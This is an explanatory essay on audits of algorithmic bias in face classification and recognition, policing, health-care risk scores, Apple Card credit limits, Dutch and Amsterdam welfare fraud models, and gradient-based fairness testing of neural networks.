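Buolamwini and Gebru's definition of error rate can confuse readers who know the COMPAS dispute. They define it as one minus the positive predictive value (PPV), which here should mean the share of faces labelled female that are female. For Microsoft that share works out at 96.5%, but they list this figure as the "true positive rate" for women, so they seem to have swapped the two names. The figures in the table are the shares of each group that the programs misclassified, which is how most people have read them.

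Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether the differences came from the photographs, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. They looked only at South Africa, whose portraits were of comparable quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women, 23.8% of whom it misclassified. The South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so a perfect score on them doesn't prove that the program rarely misclassifies such women, but the gap is too large to be chance.

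Skin colour itself may still not be the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. A paired test could have separated these explanations by changing only the skin colour in a portrait, but they did not run one. Their study compared error rates between groups, as ProPublica's did, which required knowing the correct answer for every face.

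### The second test

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++, in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported them. IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Megvii took about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the groups each program classified best and worst shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM.

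Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and that of Kairos, a much smaller firm, misclassified 22.50%. Neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. These results suggest that publicity had pushed the three named companies to act, but they don't prove it, because nobody had run the test on Amazon's or Kairos's programs in 2017, and those programs may have improved too.

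The new versions may also have improved more on portraits of politicians than on ordinary photographs. Reported error rates can also depend heavily on how a company counts errors. IBM ran its own version of the test, counting only results in which its program was at least 99% confident, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. The outside test found 16.97%.

Some companies tried to fix the problem by collecting more faces, but the way they collected them sometimes caused new problems. IBM assembled a more diverse dataset from photos on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use of their faces. In 2019 contractors collecting face scans of darker-skinned people for Google reportedly targeted homeless people and students, which Google executives called "very disturbing".

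### Tests of face recognition

Gender Shades tested programs that classify the person in a single photo as male or female, although people often cite it as a test of face recognition. Face recognition compares two photos. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the program calculates a score for how similar the two lists are. If the score is above a threshold, the program reports that the photos show the same person.

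The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, published a large test of face recognition programs in December 2019. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The images came from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Microsoft took part but Amazon did not. Craig Watson of NIST said that Amazon's cloud-based software did not work with the agency's testing procedures (Star-Advertiser, *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*).

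A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the photos from immigration applications, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had more false positives than men, but the difference was smaller than that between races.

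The differences were not inevitable. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data affect these rates. Grother and colleagues also could not detect a difference in false positives between groups for some very accurate algorithms that search databases. They advise operators to measure the accuracy of their own algorithm on their own images.

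The harm a false positive does to a person depends on how an organisation uses the software. Someone unlocking a phone only has to worry about false negatives, which a second attempt usually solves. If a shop checks customers against a list of suspected thieves, a false positive may lead staff to throw out an innocent customer.

In investigations, police may instead set the threshold to zero, so that every search returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces. If the culprit isn't in the database, all 50 are innocent. Grother and colleagues point out that the algorithm's false positive rate is then 100% for every group, and that the outcome depends on how well a human examines the candidates. The differences of 10 to 100 times therefore apply fairly directly to shops that rely on automatic alerts, but they do not show that police are 10 to 100 times as likely to wrongly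 arrest people from some groups.

In June 2020, during widespread protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market and Amazon stopped police from using its product for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not let police use its technology until Congress passed a law regulating face recognition. Police could still buy face recognition from other companies, and arrests based on wrong matches continued.

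### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, used face recognition in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. It did not tell its customers. Employees uploaded pictures of suspects to a watchlist, often blurry stills from security cameras or photos from their phones. Managers told security staff to add as many people as possible, and the list grew to tens of thousands. When the software matched a customer to a picture, staff received an alert on their phones. Most entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

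A watchlist of this size will produce many false alerts even if the software is very accurate. Suppose it has 20,000 faces and the program wrongly matches two different people once in 10 million comparisons. Each innocent customer has a 0.2% chance of setting off an alert, so a shop with 1,000 customers a day would get about two false alerts daily. For customers from a group whose false positive rate is ten times higher, the chance is about 2%.

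Rite Aid's face recognition system produced more than 900 alerts for a single picture in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. In May 2020 staff in the Bronx added a photo that set off more than 1,000 alerts over the following months, 99% of them from the Los Angeles area. The FTC alleged that employees acting on false alerts had followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and called the police.

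One of the two sources of the racial disparity was the software itself, which was more likely to produce false positives in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones, according to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023). Rite Aid did not track its false positives, so the size of the difference is hard to determine.

Rite Aid had also chosen which shops got the system. According to a passage of the complaint quoted by the digital rights group EFF, about 80% of all its shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. These figures imply that a shop in an area without a white plurality was about six times as likely to have the system. Even if error rates had been equal across groups, Black, Asian and Latino customers would have faced more false accusations because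 more of them shopped where the system was installed, a disparity that a test of the software alone would not detect.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had treated consumers unfairly by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, so the agency did not have to prove racial discrimination under civil rights law. Rite Aid had never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, even though the vendor's contract disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that banned it from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

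Rite Aid said the program was a pilot in a limited number of shops and that the company had stopped using it before the FTC began investigating, VentureBeat reported. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations at trial.

### Robert Williams's arrest

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. He was the first person publicly known to have been arrested because of a false face recognition match. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes how the arrest happened.

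A thief had stolen several watches from a Shinola shop in 2018. Detroit police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned the photo from Williams's expired driving licence as a possible match. Officers put Williams in a photo lineup and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who picked him. She had not been there on the day of the theft and had only watched the same video. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate how unreliable the match and the lineup were.

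The lineup added almost nothing to the software's match, although it looked like a second piece of evidence. The software had searched for someone who looked like the man in the video. The contractor then compared the lineup with her memory of the same video, so she was likely to choose the same person. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this "a rigged lineup". Even an eyewitness to the theft could have made the same mistake, because a search of a large database can turn up strangers who closely resemble the culprit.

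Prosecutors dropped the charges, and police later called their own work on the case "shoddy", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Williams sued in 2021. In June 2024 the city agreed to change its rules and pay him $300,000, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024).

Detroit police may no longer hold a lineup based only on a face recognition lead, or seek an arrest warrant based only on a lead and a lineup. A detective must record independent evidence and get approval from two supervisors. Investigators must also record how many other photos of the suspect were in the database but did not come up in the search. If the database held five photos of a man and the search returned only one, that is a reason to doubt the match. The city also agreed to review every case since 2017 in which police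 used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

When the city settled, everyone known to have been wrongfully arrested this way in Detroit, including Williams, was Black. The ACLU attributes this partly to the software's higher error rates for people of colour. That is plausible given NIST's results, but the arrests alone don't establish it. If police run more searches for Black suspects, more of the people wrongly matched will be Black even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Distinguishing these explanations would require a record of all searches by race, including those that didn't lead to an arrest.

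### Later arrests and a ruling in Kentucky

By June 2026, more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the US had been linked to face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). The true number may be higher, because defendants do not always learn that police used the software. The Florida man is suing several law enforcement agencies, as ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) also reported.

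One of the longest known detentions began in July 2025, when US Marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she looked after four young children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had matched her face to a suspect's, and she spent six months in jail. She is seeking $10 million from the city and a detective, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She alleges that police treated the match as enough to justify an arrest and had no other evidence, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

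A federal judge in Kentucky ruled on this practice on 6 November 2026. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects officials from paying damages.

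The judge only refused to dismiss the suit, so Osorio still has to prove that the detective relied on the match alone. His complaint also raises some doubt about how much written rules can achieve. Florence police already had a policy that a face recognition match was only a lead and could not establish identity, yet Osorio alleges that the detective arrested him without properly checking who he was. Detroit's agreement is stricter because it requires two supervisors to approve a warrant application and gives prosecutors a record of the search.

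## Health care, a credit card and Dutch childcare benefits, 2019–2021

Alain Vizcay Osorio could show that he had not been at the bank. People scored by a program for medical care, credit or fraud checks rarely have such proof, because nothing shows what their score should have been. Investigators therefore had to use other evidence, which they found in signs of patients' illness for an American health-care program, in a bank's files for a disputed credit card, and in the scorecards of a risk model at the Dutch tax office.

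### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems buy programs that identify patients with complex needs, so they can offer those patients extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score and had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

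The bias arose because the program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient would be. Sicker patients usually cost more because they need more treatment. But Black patients in the United States have worse access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on white patients.

Suppose, for example, that hospitals spend $3,000 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient but only $2,000 on each condition of a Black patient, who gets fewer appointments. A program learns to predict a patient's bill for the next year from past patients' records, which include earlier bills but not race. Because patients with low bills one year tend to have low bills the next, the program predicts about $12,000 for a white patient with four conditions and about $8,000 for a Black patient with four. If the hospital offers extra help to everyone with a prediction of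 $12,000 or more, the white patient qualifies, but a Black patient would need six conditions to qualify.

Both predictions are accurate. Anyone who compared the program's predicted bills with actual ones would find no racial bias, and would probably conclude that it worked well. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they compared the scores with patients' health instead. Researchers who studied COMPAS could not make a similar comparison, because they had records of arrests but not of crimes.

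Leaving out race doesn't help in the example, because the earlier bills already reflect unequal access to care. If the program's only input were a complete list of each patient's conditions, two patients with the same four conditions would get the same prediction, whatever their race. The bias therefore requires both a target that understates one group's needs and inputs that indicate whose needs it understates.

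Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the total number of places stayed the same, Black patients had been getting 62% fewer places than they would have without the bias. This is consistent with the team's statement that the bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half.

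These numbers describe what a corrected program would do. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues said they had studied one program at one academic medical centre and that their findings might not apply elsewhere. The 62% figure therefore cannot simply be applied to the millions of patients the program affects. The mechanism is more general, because other programs of this type also predict cost and could have the same fault if spending on their patients is similarly unequal.

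The team later developed a corrected version that was both fairer and more accurate, so this case was unusual in requiring no trade-off between the two. The original program accurately predicted cost, which may be useful to an insurer that only wants to forecast its spending but is the wrong target for a hospital deciding who needs help.

Predicting illness also has problems, because a program can learn only from recorded illnesses, and people who rarely see a doctor may have several undiagnosed ones. A corrected program that relied entirely on diagnoses could still underestimate the needs of patients with the worst access to care.

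### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. Apple's advertisements described it as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman decided who got one and how much they could borrow.

On 7 November David Heinemeier Hansson, a tech entrepreneur, complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns, and she had the higher credit score, according to DP Tribune's *New York's Department of Financial Services says Apple Card program didn't violate*. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that his limit was ten times his wife's although they had "no separate bank or credit card accounts or any separate assets", according to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

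The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and found no unlawful discrimination. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how the Department read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the period between the card's launch and the first complaints. The Department used regression, as ProPublica had for COMPAS, and concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. It also found no policy of giving women lower limits.

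Goldman explained its decision in each case that customers had complained about to the Department, citing reasons such as the applicant's income, debts, credit score or missed payments. Couples who thought of their finances as shared often had different credit files. Only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several credit cards and the other only one. Lenders generally treat a long record of handling several kinds of credit as a sign that someone will repay.

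The card's rules made these differences easier to notice. Couples often share a credit card by making one spouse an authorised user, whose credit history the lender doesn't check. Apple Card did not allow this, so a husband and wife who both wanted to use it had to apply separately and could then compare their limits.

Hansson and his wife filed joint tax returns, but they were two applicants with separate borrowing histories. The couples' comparisons were therefore not true paired tests like Collier's. A twentyfold difference was a good reason to investigate, but it could not show that sex was the cause.

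Within days, Goldman raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'. This showed that it could review a limit quickly, although its rule at the time made customers wait six months before asking for an increase. The bank then dropped the rule. The increases don't show that the original limits were biased, since a bank facing this much publicity might have done the same for anyone.

The Department's conclusion is fairly strong evidence that Goldman did not apply a harsher standard to women. The sample was very large, and the Department could examine bank records that the people complaining on Twitter could not see. But its report does not give the size of any remaining difference between women and men, a margin of error, or a full list of the characteristics the Department held equal. Outsiders also can't check the Apple Card analysis the way Barenstein checked ProPublica's COMPAS data,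 because they don't have the kind of access that let him find the mistake there.

The report also doesn't state whether women as a whole got lower limits than men. The Department compared women with men who had similar credit records, much as Tramèr and colleagues compared Berkeley applicants within the same department. If couples more often put only the husband's name on the mortgage, only he builds a credit record from it. This disadvantage lowers the wife's limit, but an analysis that compares people with similar credit records doesn't detect it.

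The Department acknowledged that credit scoring can comply with the law and still "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality". It gave the example of payday loans, which lenders seldom report to credit agencies when the borrower repays. Unpaid loans often do appear in credit reports, so defaulting can lower a borrower's score but repaying usually doesn't raise it. The Department added that most people who complained about Apple Card otherwise had good access to credit, and that clearing the card did not prove that access to credit was equal.

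The Department did criticise the customer service. American law requires lenders to explain why they refused an applicant, but not why they gave an approved customer a particular limit. Goldman had been under pressure to meet launch dates and seemed unprepared for customers who were surprised by its decisions. Apple later published an explanation of how the bank set credit terms. In June 2020 the two companies started a programme to give some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions for qualifying. By the time of the Department's report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved for a card.

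### Nationality in the Dutch risk model

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare, from a third for high-income families to 96% for some low-income ones. About 583,000 households receive this benefit. The tax office pays it in advance and works out the correct amount later, which leaves the benefit open to fraud. In one notorious case, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The tax office had been concentrating more on fraud since 2011, and this case led it to do so even more.

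In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using what it called a risk classification model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described the model in its July 2020 report on the use of applicants' nationality, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, to give every application a score from 0 to 1. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher its score. Each month, staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand.

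One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director of the benefits department told the authority that not being Dutch raised an applicant's risk score but could not produce a high score on its own. A scorecard from May 2018 assigned 8 points to one value of this indicator and −1 to the other, but it is hard to determine how much the indicator mattered without the weights of the others.

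Nationality was a direct input to this model, unlike race in COMPAS, so a paired test that changed only this field could have revealed its effect. The finance minister later explained that the tax office had deliberately included the indicator because of what staff had found during earlier checks. If those checks had concentrated on foreigners, staff would have found more mistakes among foreigners even if Dutch parents made just as many.

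The tax office could respond to a high score by holding back the payment and asking the family for documents. A member of staff then made the decision, so a high score did not lead directly to an accusation of fraud. But staff knew only that the model had flagged the file as suspicious. They couldn't see which indicators had produced the score, so they couldn't discount one that was high partly because the parent was foreign.

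The authority accepted that the tax office needed to know applicants' nationality for some purposes, because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands legally. But the indicator treated all foreigners alike, whether or not they lived there legally. The authority described a more precise indicator that would have grouped Dutch citizens with EU citizens registered in a Dutch municipality and other foreigners with a valid residence permit. Because a less intrusive method was available, the authority judged the use of nationality unnecessary and therefore unlawful, and it also found this use discriminatory.

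The tax office removed the nationality indicator in October 2018 because nationality no longer helped to predict mistakes when it retrained the model, not because anyone had objected to discrimination. It thought nationality had stopped being useful partly because better public information and an improved application form had reduced the number of incorrect applications.

### Searches by hand

The model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. Dual nationality mattered in the tax office's separate work on organised fraud, where officials searched the records themselves. Press reports, such as DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022), often state that the tax office treated dual nationality as a sign of risk, which is misleading as a description of the model.

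After a suspicion arose, these officials typically requested a list of the people involved, including their nationalities, because they believed a shared background might point to an organised scheme. All 213 such searches they ran between May 2018 and February 2019 included nationality. In 2014, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they retrieved information on all of the roughly 6,000 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, including those who were also Dutch. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest", according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

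Outsiders noticed these practices before they knew much about the model. A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax office kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, a nursery in Almere complained that half its parents had lost their benefits and that almost all of those who lost them were of foreign origin.

When the data protection authority asked about this in July 2017, the tax office replied that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of benefits admitted that these statements had been wrong or incomplete. If the tax office had answered accurately in 2017, the authority might have learned about the indicator while it was still in use.

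Amnesty argued that the model amounted to racial profiling. The Dutch government objected that considering whether somebody was a citizen did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty was right to reject this, because people without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. The objection also fits poorly with the finance minister's statement to the data protection authority a year earlier that non-Dutch applicants had been more likely to face a manual check and that this should never have happened.

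Calling the indicator racial profiling is more debatable, because nationality was a rough proxy for ethnicity. The indicator would have raised the score of a white German parent but not that of a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco. Amnesty's description fits the officials' searches by specific nationality better than it fits the model.

### How much harm came from the model

Nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model probably selected only a minority of these families, although many accounts blame an algorithm for the accusations. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent staff about 7,000 between the start of 2013 and October 2018, and some of those were incorrect. This estimate is rough because the tax office also said it checked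 nearly everything with a score above 0.8, possibly more than 100 applications in some months. Still, many of the accused must have come under suspicion in other ways, such as investigations of a whole nursery or childminding agency.

Amnesty describes the model as "a small but important" part of the scandal. Much of the damage came from how the tax office treated families after they were selected. A missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own share of the costs was enough for the office to demand back everything it had paid. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however minor the mistake. When parents asked what they had done wrong, the tax office often did not answer.

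The tax office automatically applied a second label, deliberate intent or gross negligence, to any alleged fraudster who had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. These parents had to repay the whole debt at once instead of in instalments. The tax office also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

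Even without a classifier, these rules hit poor families hardest. Suppose two families each spend €15,000 a year on childcare and each forget a signature. The high-income family has received about €5,000 in benefits and the low-income family €14,400. If the tax office demands everything back, the poorer family owes almost three times as much for the same mistake. The rules would also have affected immigrants disproportionately, even without mentioning nationality, because immigrants in the Netherlands are more likely to have low incomes.

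Removing nationality from the model would have changed which families staff checked, but those they checked would have faced the same debts. Under gentler rules, a biased score would still have been unlawful, but most parents would only have had a payment delayed and been asked for documents. Instead, families went into debt, and some lost their homes or broke up under the strain.

### Resignation, compensation and fines

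A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the tax office had done parents an unprecedented injustice. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government promised €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, and more to those with larger losses.

By June 2021, 42,000 people had come forward as victims and 19,000 had received compensation. The process was already troubled by a complicated procedure and political demands that kept changing. That October, the responsible state secretary warned that settling the cases could still take a very long time. Amnesty objected that a fixed sum offered nothing specifically for discrimination, so a parent whom the tax office had selected partly for being foreign would get the same minimum as any other parent.

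The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021. Its decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), lists three violations: keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities until June 2020, using nationality in the risk model, and using it in the searches for organised fraud. The authority normally limits fines to €1 million per breach but considered these too serious for that limit, according to Out-Law News' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*. Curaçao Chronicle (2021) reported that the state secretary called the fine "very painful" and did not contest it.

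In April 2022 the authority fined the tax office a second time, €3.7 million, for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that covered more than childcare benefits. The list contained 270,000 people, many of whom the tax office had wrongly labelled as fraudsters, according to the Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Both fines were records for the authority but small compared with the cost of compensation. The first fine equals the minimum compensation payment to about 92 families.

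### Amsterdam tests its model first

In 2019, Amsterdam's city government began designing Smart Check, a program to pick out welfare applications that might contain errors. The city wanted to avoid repeating the childcare scandal. It tested the program for bias before relying on it, which Rotterdam had never done with its welfare model. It also consulted outside experts and gave journalists the code.

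Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, age and nationality, as well as obvious proxies such as postcodes. They trained the program on about 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose scores people could trace back to the characteristics. Staff would therefore have been able to see the reasons for a score, unlike the Dutch tax officials who received a score without reasons.

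The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined those that the program flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although the program left out nationality and postcodes, it was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

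How biased the program looked depended on the measure. These figures for its original version come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation for which journalists designed tests and the city ran them on its confidential data:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
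| False positive rate: share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. As in the COMPAS dispute, the groups had different base rates. The table implies that city staff judged that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigating.

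The city chose the second measure because it wanted mistaken investigations to burden each group equally. An innocent applicant might prefer the third. Suppose the program had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, which the city would have counted as a complete success. With the same base rates, an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 28% chance of being flagged, and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance. A smaller share of the non-Dutch group was innocent, so the same number of mistakes per 100 applicants would have fallen on fewer innocent people.

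To reduce the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had needed investigating, they gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. Among people whose applications had been in order, they did the opposite. This weakened the link between errors and any characteristic associated with a non-Western nationality. Afterwards the program wrongly flagged almost the same share of people with Western and non-Western nationalities.

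The improvement made other disparities worse. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents, whom the program had already been more likely to flag by mistake, became worse off relative to other applicants. The city had not checked the results for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing the totals for migrants might still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain areas, treated unfairly in ways that would be hard to detect.

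### The pilot

In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop. They argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead and ran the corrected program on about 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023.

Smart Check's bias had reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city had intended. It was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating, although internal tests had indicated a 20% improvement.

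The program probably flagged too many people because more than half of the past cases in its training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the score at which it flagged someone. Lighthouse found no equally simple explanation for the reversal.

Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Lighthouse gives no margin of error, and 1,600 applications is a small sample for this comparison. If half came from women and the program wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean about 132 women and 108 men were wrongly flagged. If the program treated the sexes identically, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eleven. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that the city couldn't be confident in its correction than that Smart Check was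 biased against women.

The data have other weaknesses. When the city repeated parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not fully reproduce its results. The investigators' judgement of who needed investigating was also partly subjective, so some flags counted as wrong may have been correct.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the program, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended it in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. The early tests and short pilot limited the harm to a few months of applications, whereas the tax office used its model for more than five years.

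Bias in Amsterdam's welfare checks continued after the pilot ended, because caseworkers took over the screening again. While testing Smart Check, the city had found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center. In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

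## Testing neural networks and language models, 2020–2026

Amsterdam's developers chose a type of model whose scores people could trace to an applicant's characteristics. A neural network is much harder to interpret. It passes each input through layers of simple calculations that depend on thousands or even billions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule that a caseworker could look up. Testers therefore have to find discrimination by running the network on many inputs, and the first tools did this badly.

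In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried Aequitas on a six-layer network trained on the Adult census data. In 1,000 first attempts, it found only 37 people whose predicted income changed with their sex. This was partly because Aequitas learns one set of probabilities for which attributes to change and uses it for everyone. In a neural network, an extra hour of work a week may greatly affect the prediction for one person and barely affect it for another. Aequitas also kept generating test cases it had already tried.

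The symbolic-execution method of Agarwal and colleagues adapts to each person, but its small decision tree probably approximates a complex network poorly. It was also slower than Aequitas, taking 2,128 seconds rather than 158 to find 1,000 discriminatory instances for sex in the census data.

### Following the gradient

Zhang and colleagues released ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) for tables of data in 2020 and extended it to text in 2021. It uses the network's gradients to find which small changes to a given input would most affect the network's output. Gradients take little computation, and the standard software for building networks already calculates them because training requires them.

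Suppose a network predicts a high income for anyone who scores above 0.50. It gives a man 0.56 and an otherwise identical woman 0.53, so both get the same prediction and a paired test finds no bias. If the gradients show that both scores fall by about 0.02 for each step down in education, lowering both people's education by two steps will bring the scores to about 0.52 and 0.49, and only the man will get the high prediction. A random search might have tried many other changes before it tried education.

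ADF's first phase, the global phase, looks for discriminatory instances among many different kinds of people:

1. ADF sorts the training records into clusters and takes starting records from each cluster in turn.
2. It tries every other value of the protected attribute. If the decision changes, it saves the record and moves on to the next.
3. If the decision stays the same, ADF picks the altered version whose score differs most from the original's.
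4. It calculates the gradients for both versions. Where they point the same way for an unprotected attribute, it moves that attribute one step, in both versions, in the direction that makes the network less sure of the correct answer. This usually brings both closer to the point where the prediction changes.
5. It repeats the paired test on the new pair, and gives up after ten rounds.

The local phase then searches around each discriminatory instance. This time, ADF is more likely to change attributes that hardly affect either version's score, so that the two versions keep their different predictions. For each attribute, it adds the sizes of the two gradients and makes the chance of picking that attribute inversely proportional to the total. In one example, weekly working hours barely affected the network's output, so ADF had a 61% chance of picking them. It changed 41 hours to 40 and found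 another discriminatory instance.

Zhang and colleagues report that ADF found 24.95 times as many discriminatory instances as Aequitas, on average, in three tables of data. These are the results for each protected attribute:

| Data and attribute | First-phase finds, Aequitas | First-phase finds, ADF | All finds, Aequitas | All finds, ADF | Seconds per 1,000 finds, Aequitas | Seconds per 1,000 finds, ADF |
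|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 101 | 658 | 6,045 | 256,980 | 173 | 59 |
| Census, race | 95 | 456 | 4,737 | 139,179 | 129 | 66 |
| Census, sex | 37 | 334 | 2,930 | 47,644 | 158 | 79 |
| Bank marketing, age | 43 | 872 | 8,949 | 364,758 | 191 | 107 |
| German Credit, age | 175 | 594 | 38,479 | 233,664 | 176 | 65 |
| German Credit, sex | 47 | 451 | 4,996 | 73,497 | 156 | 103 |

The 25-fold gain exaggerates how much better ADF was. Each tool got up to 1,000 further attempts for every instance it found in the first phase, so ADF, which found many more in that phase, also ran many more tests. The last two columns are a fairer comparison. ADF needed about half as much time as Aequitas, and about a seventh as much as the symbolic method, to find the same number of instances.

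As with Aequitas, a high count doesn't mean the tool found many separate faults. The local phase deliberately changes attributes that have little effect on the network's output, so many of the 47,644 instances for sex may describe nearly the same person with slightly different working hours.

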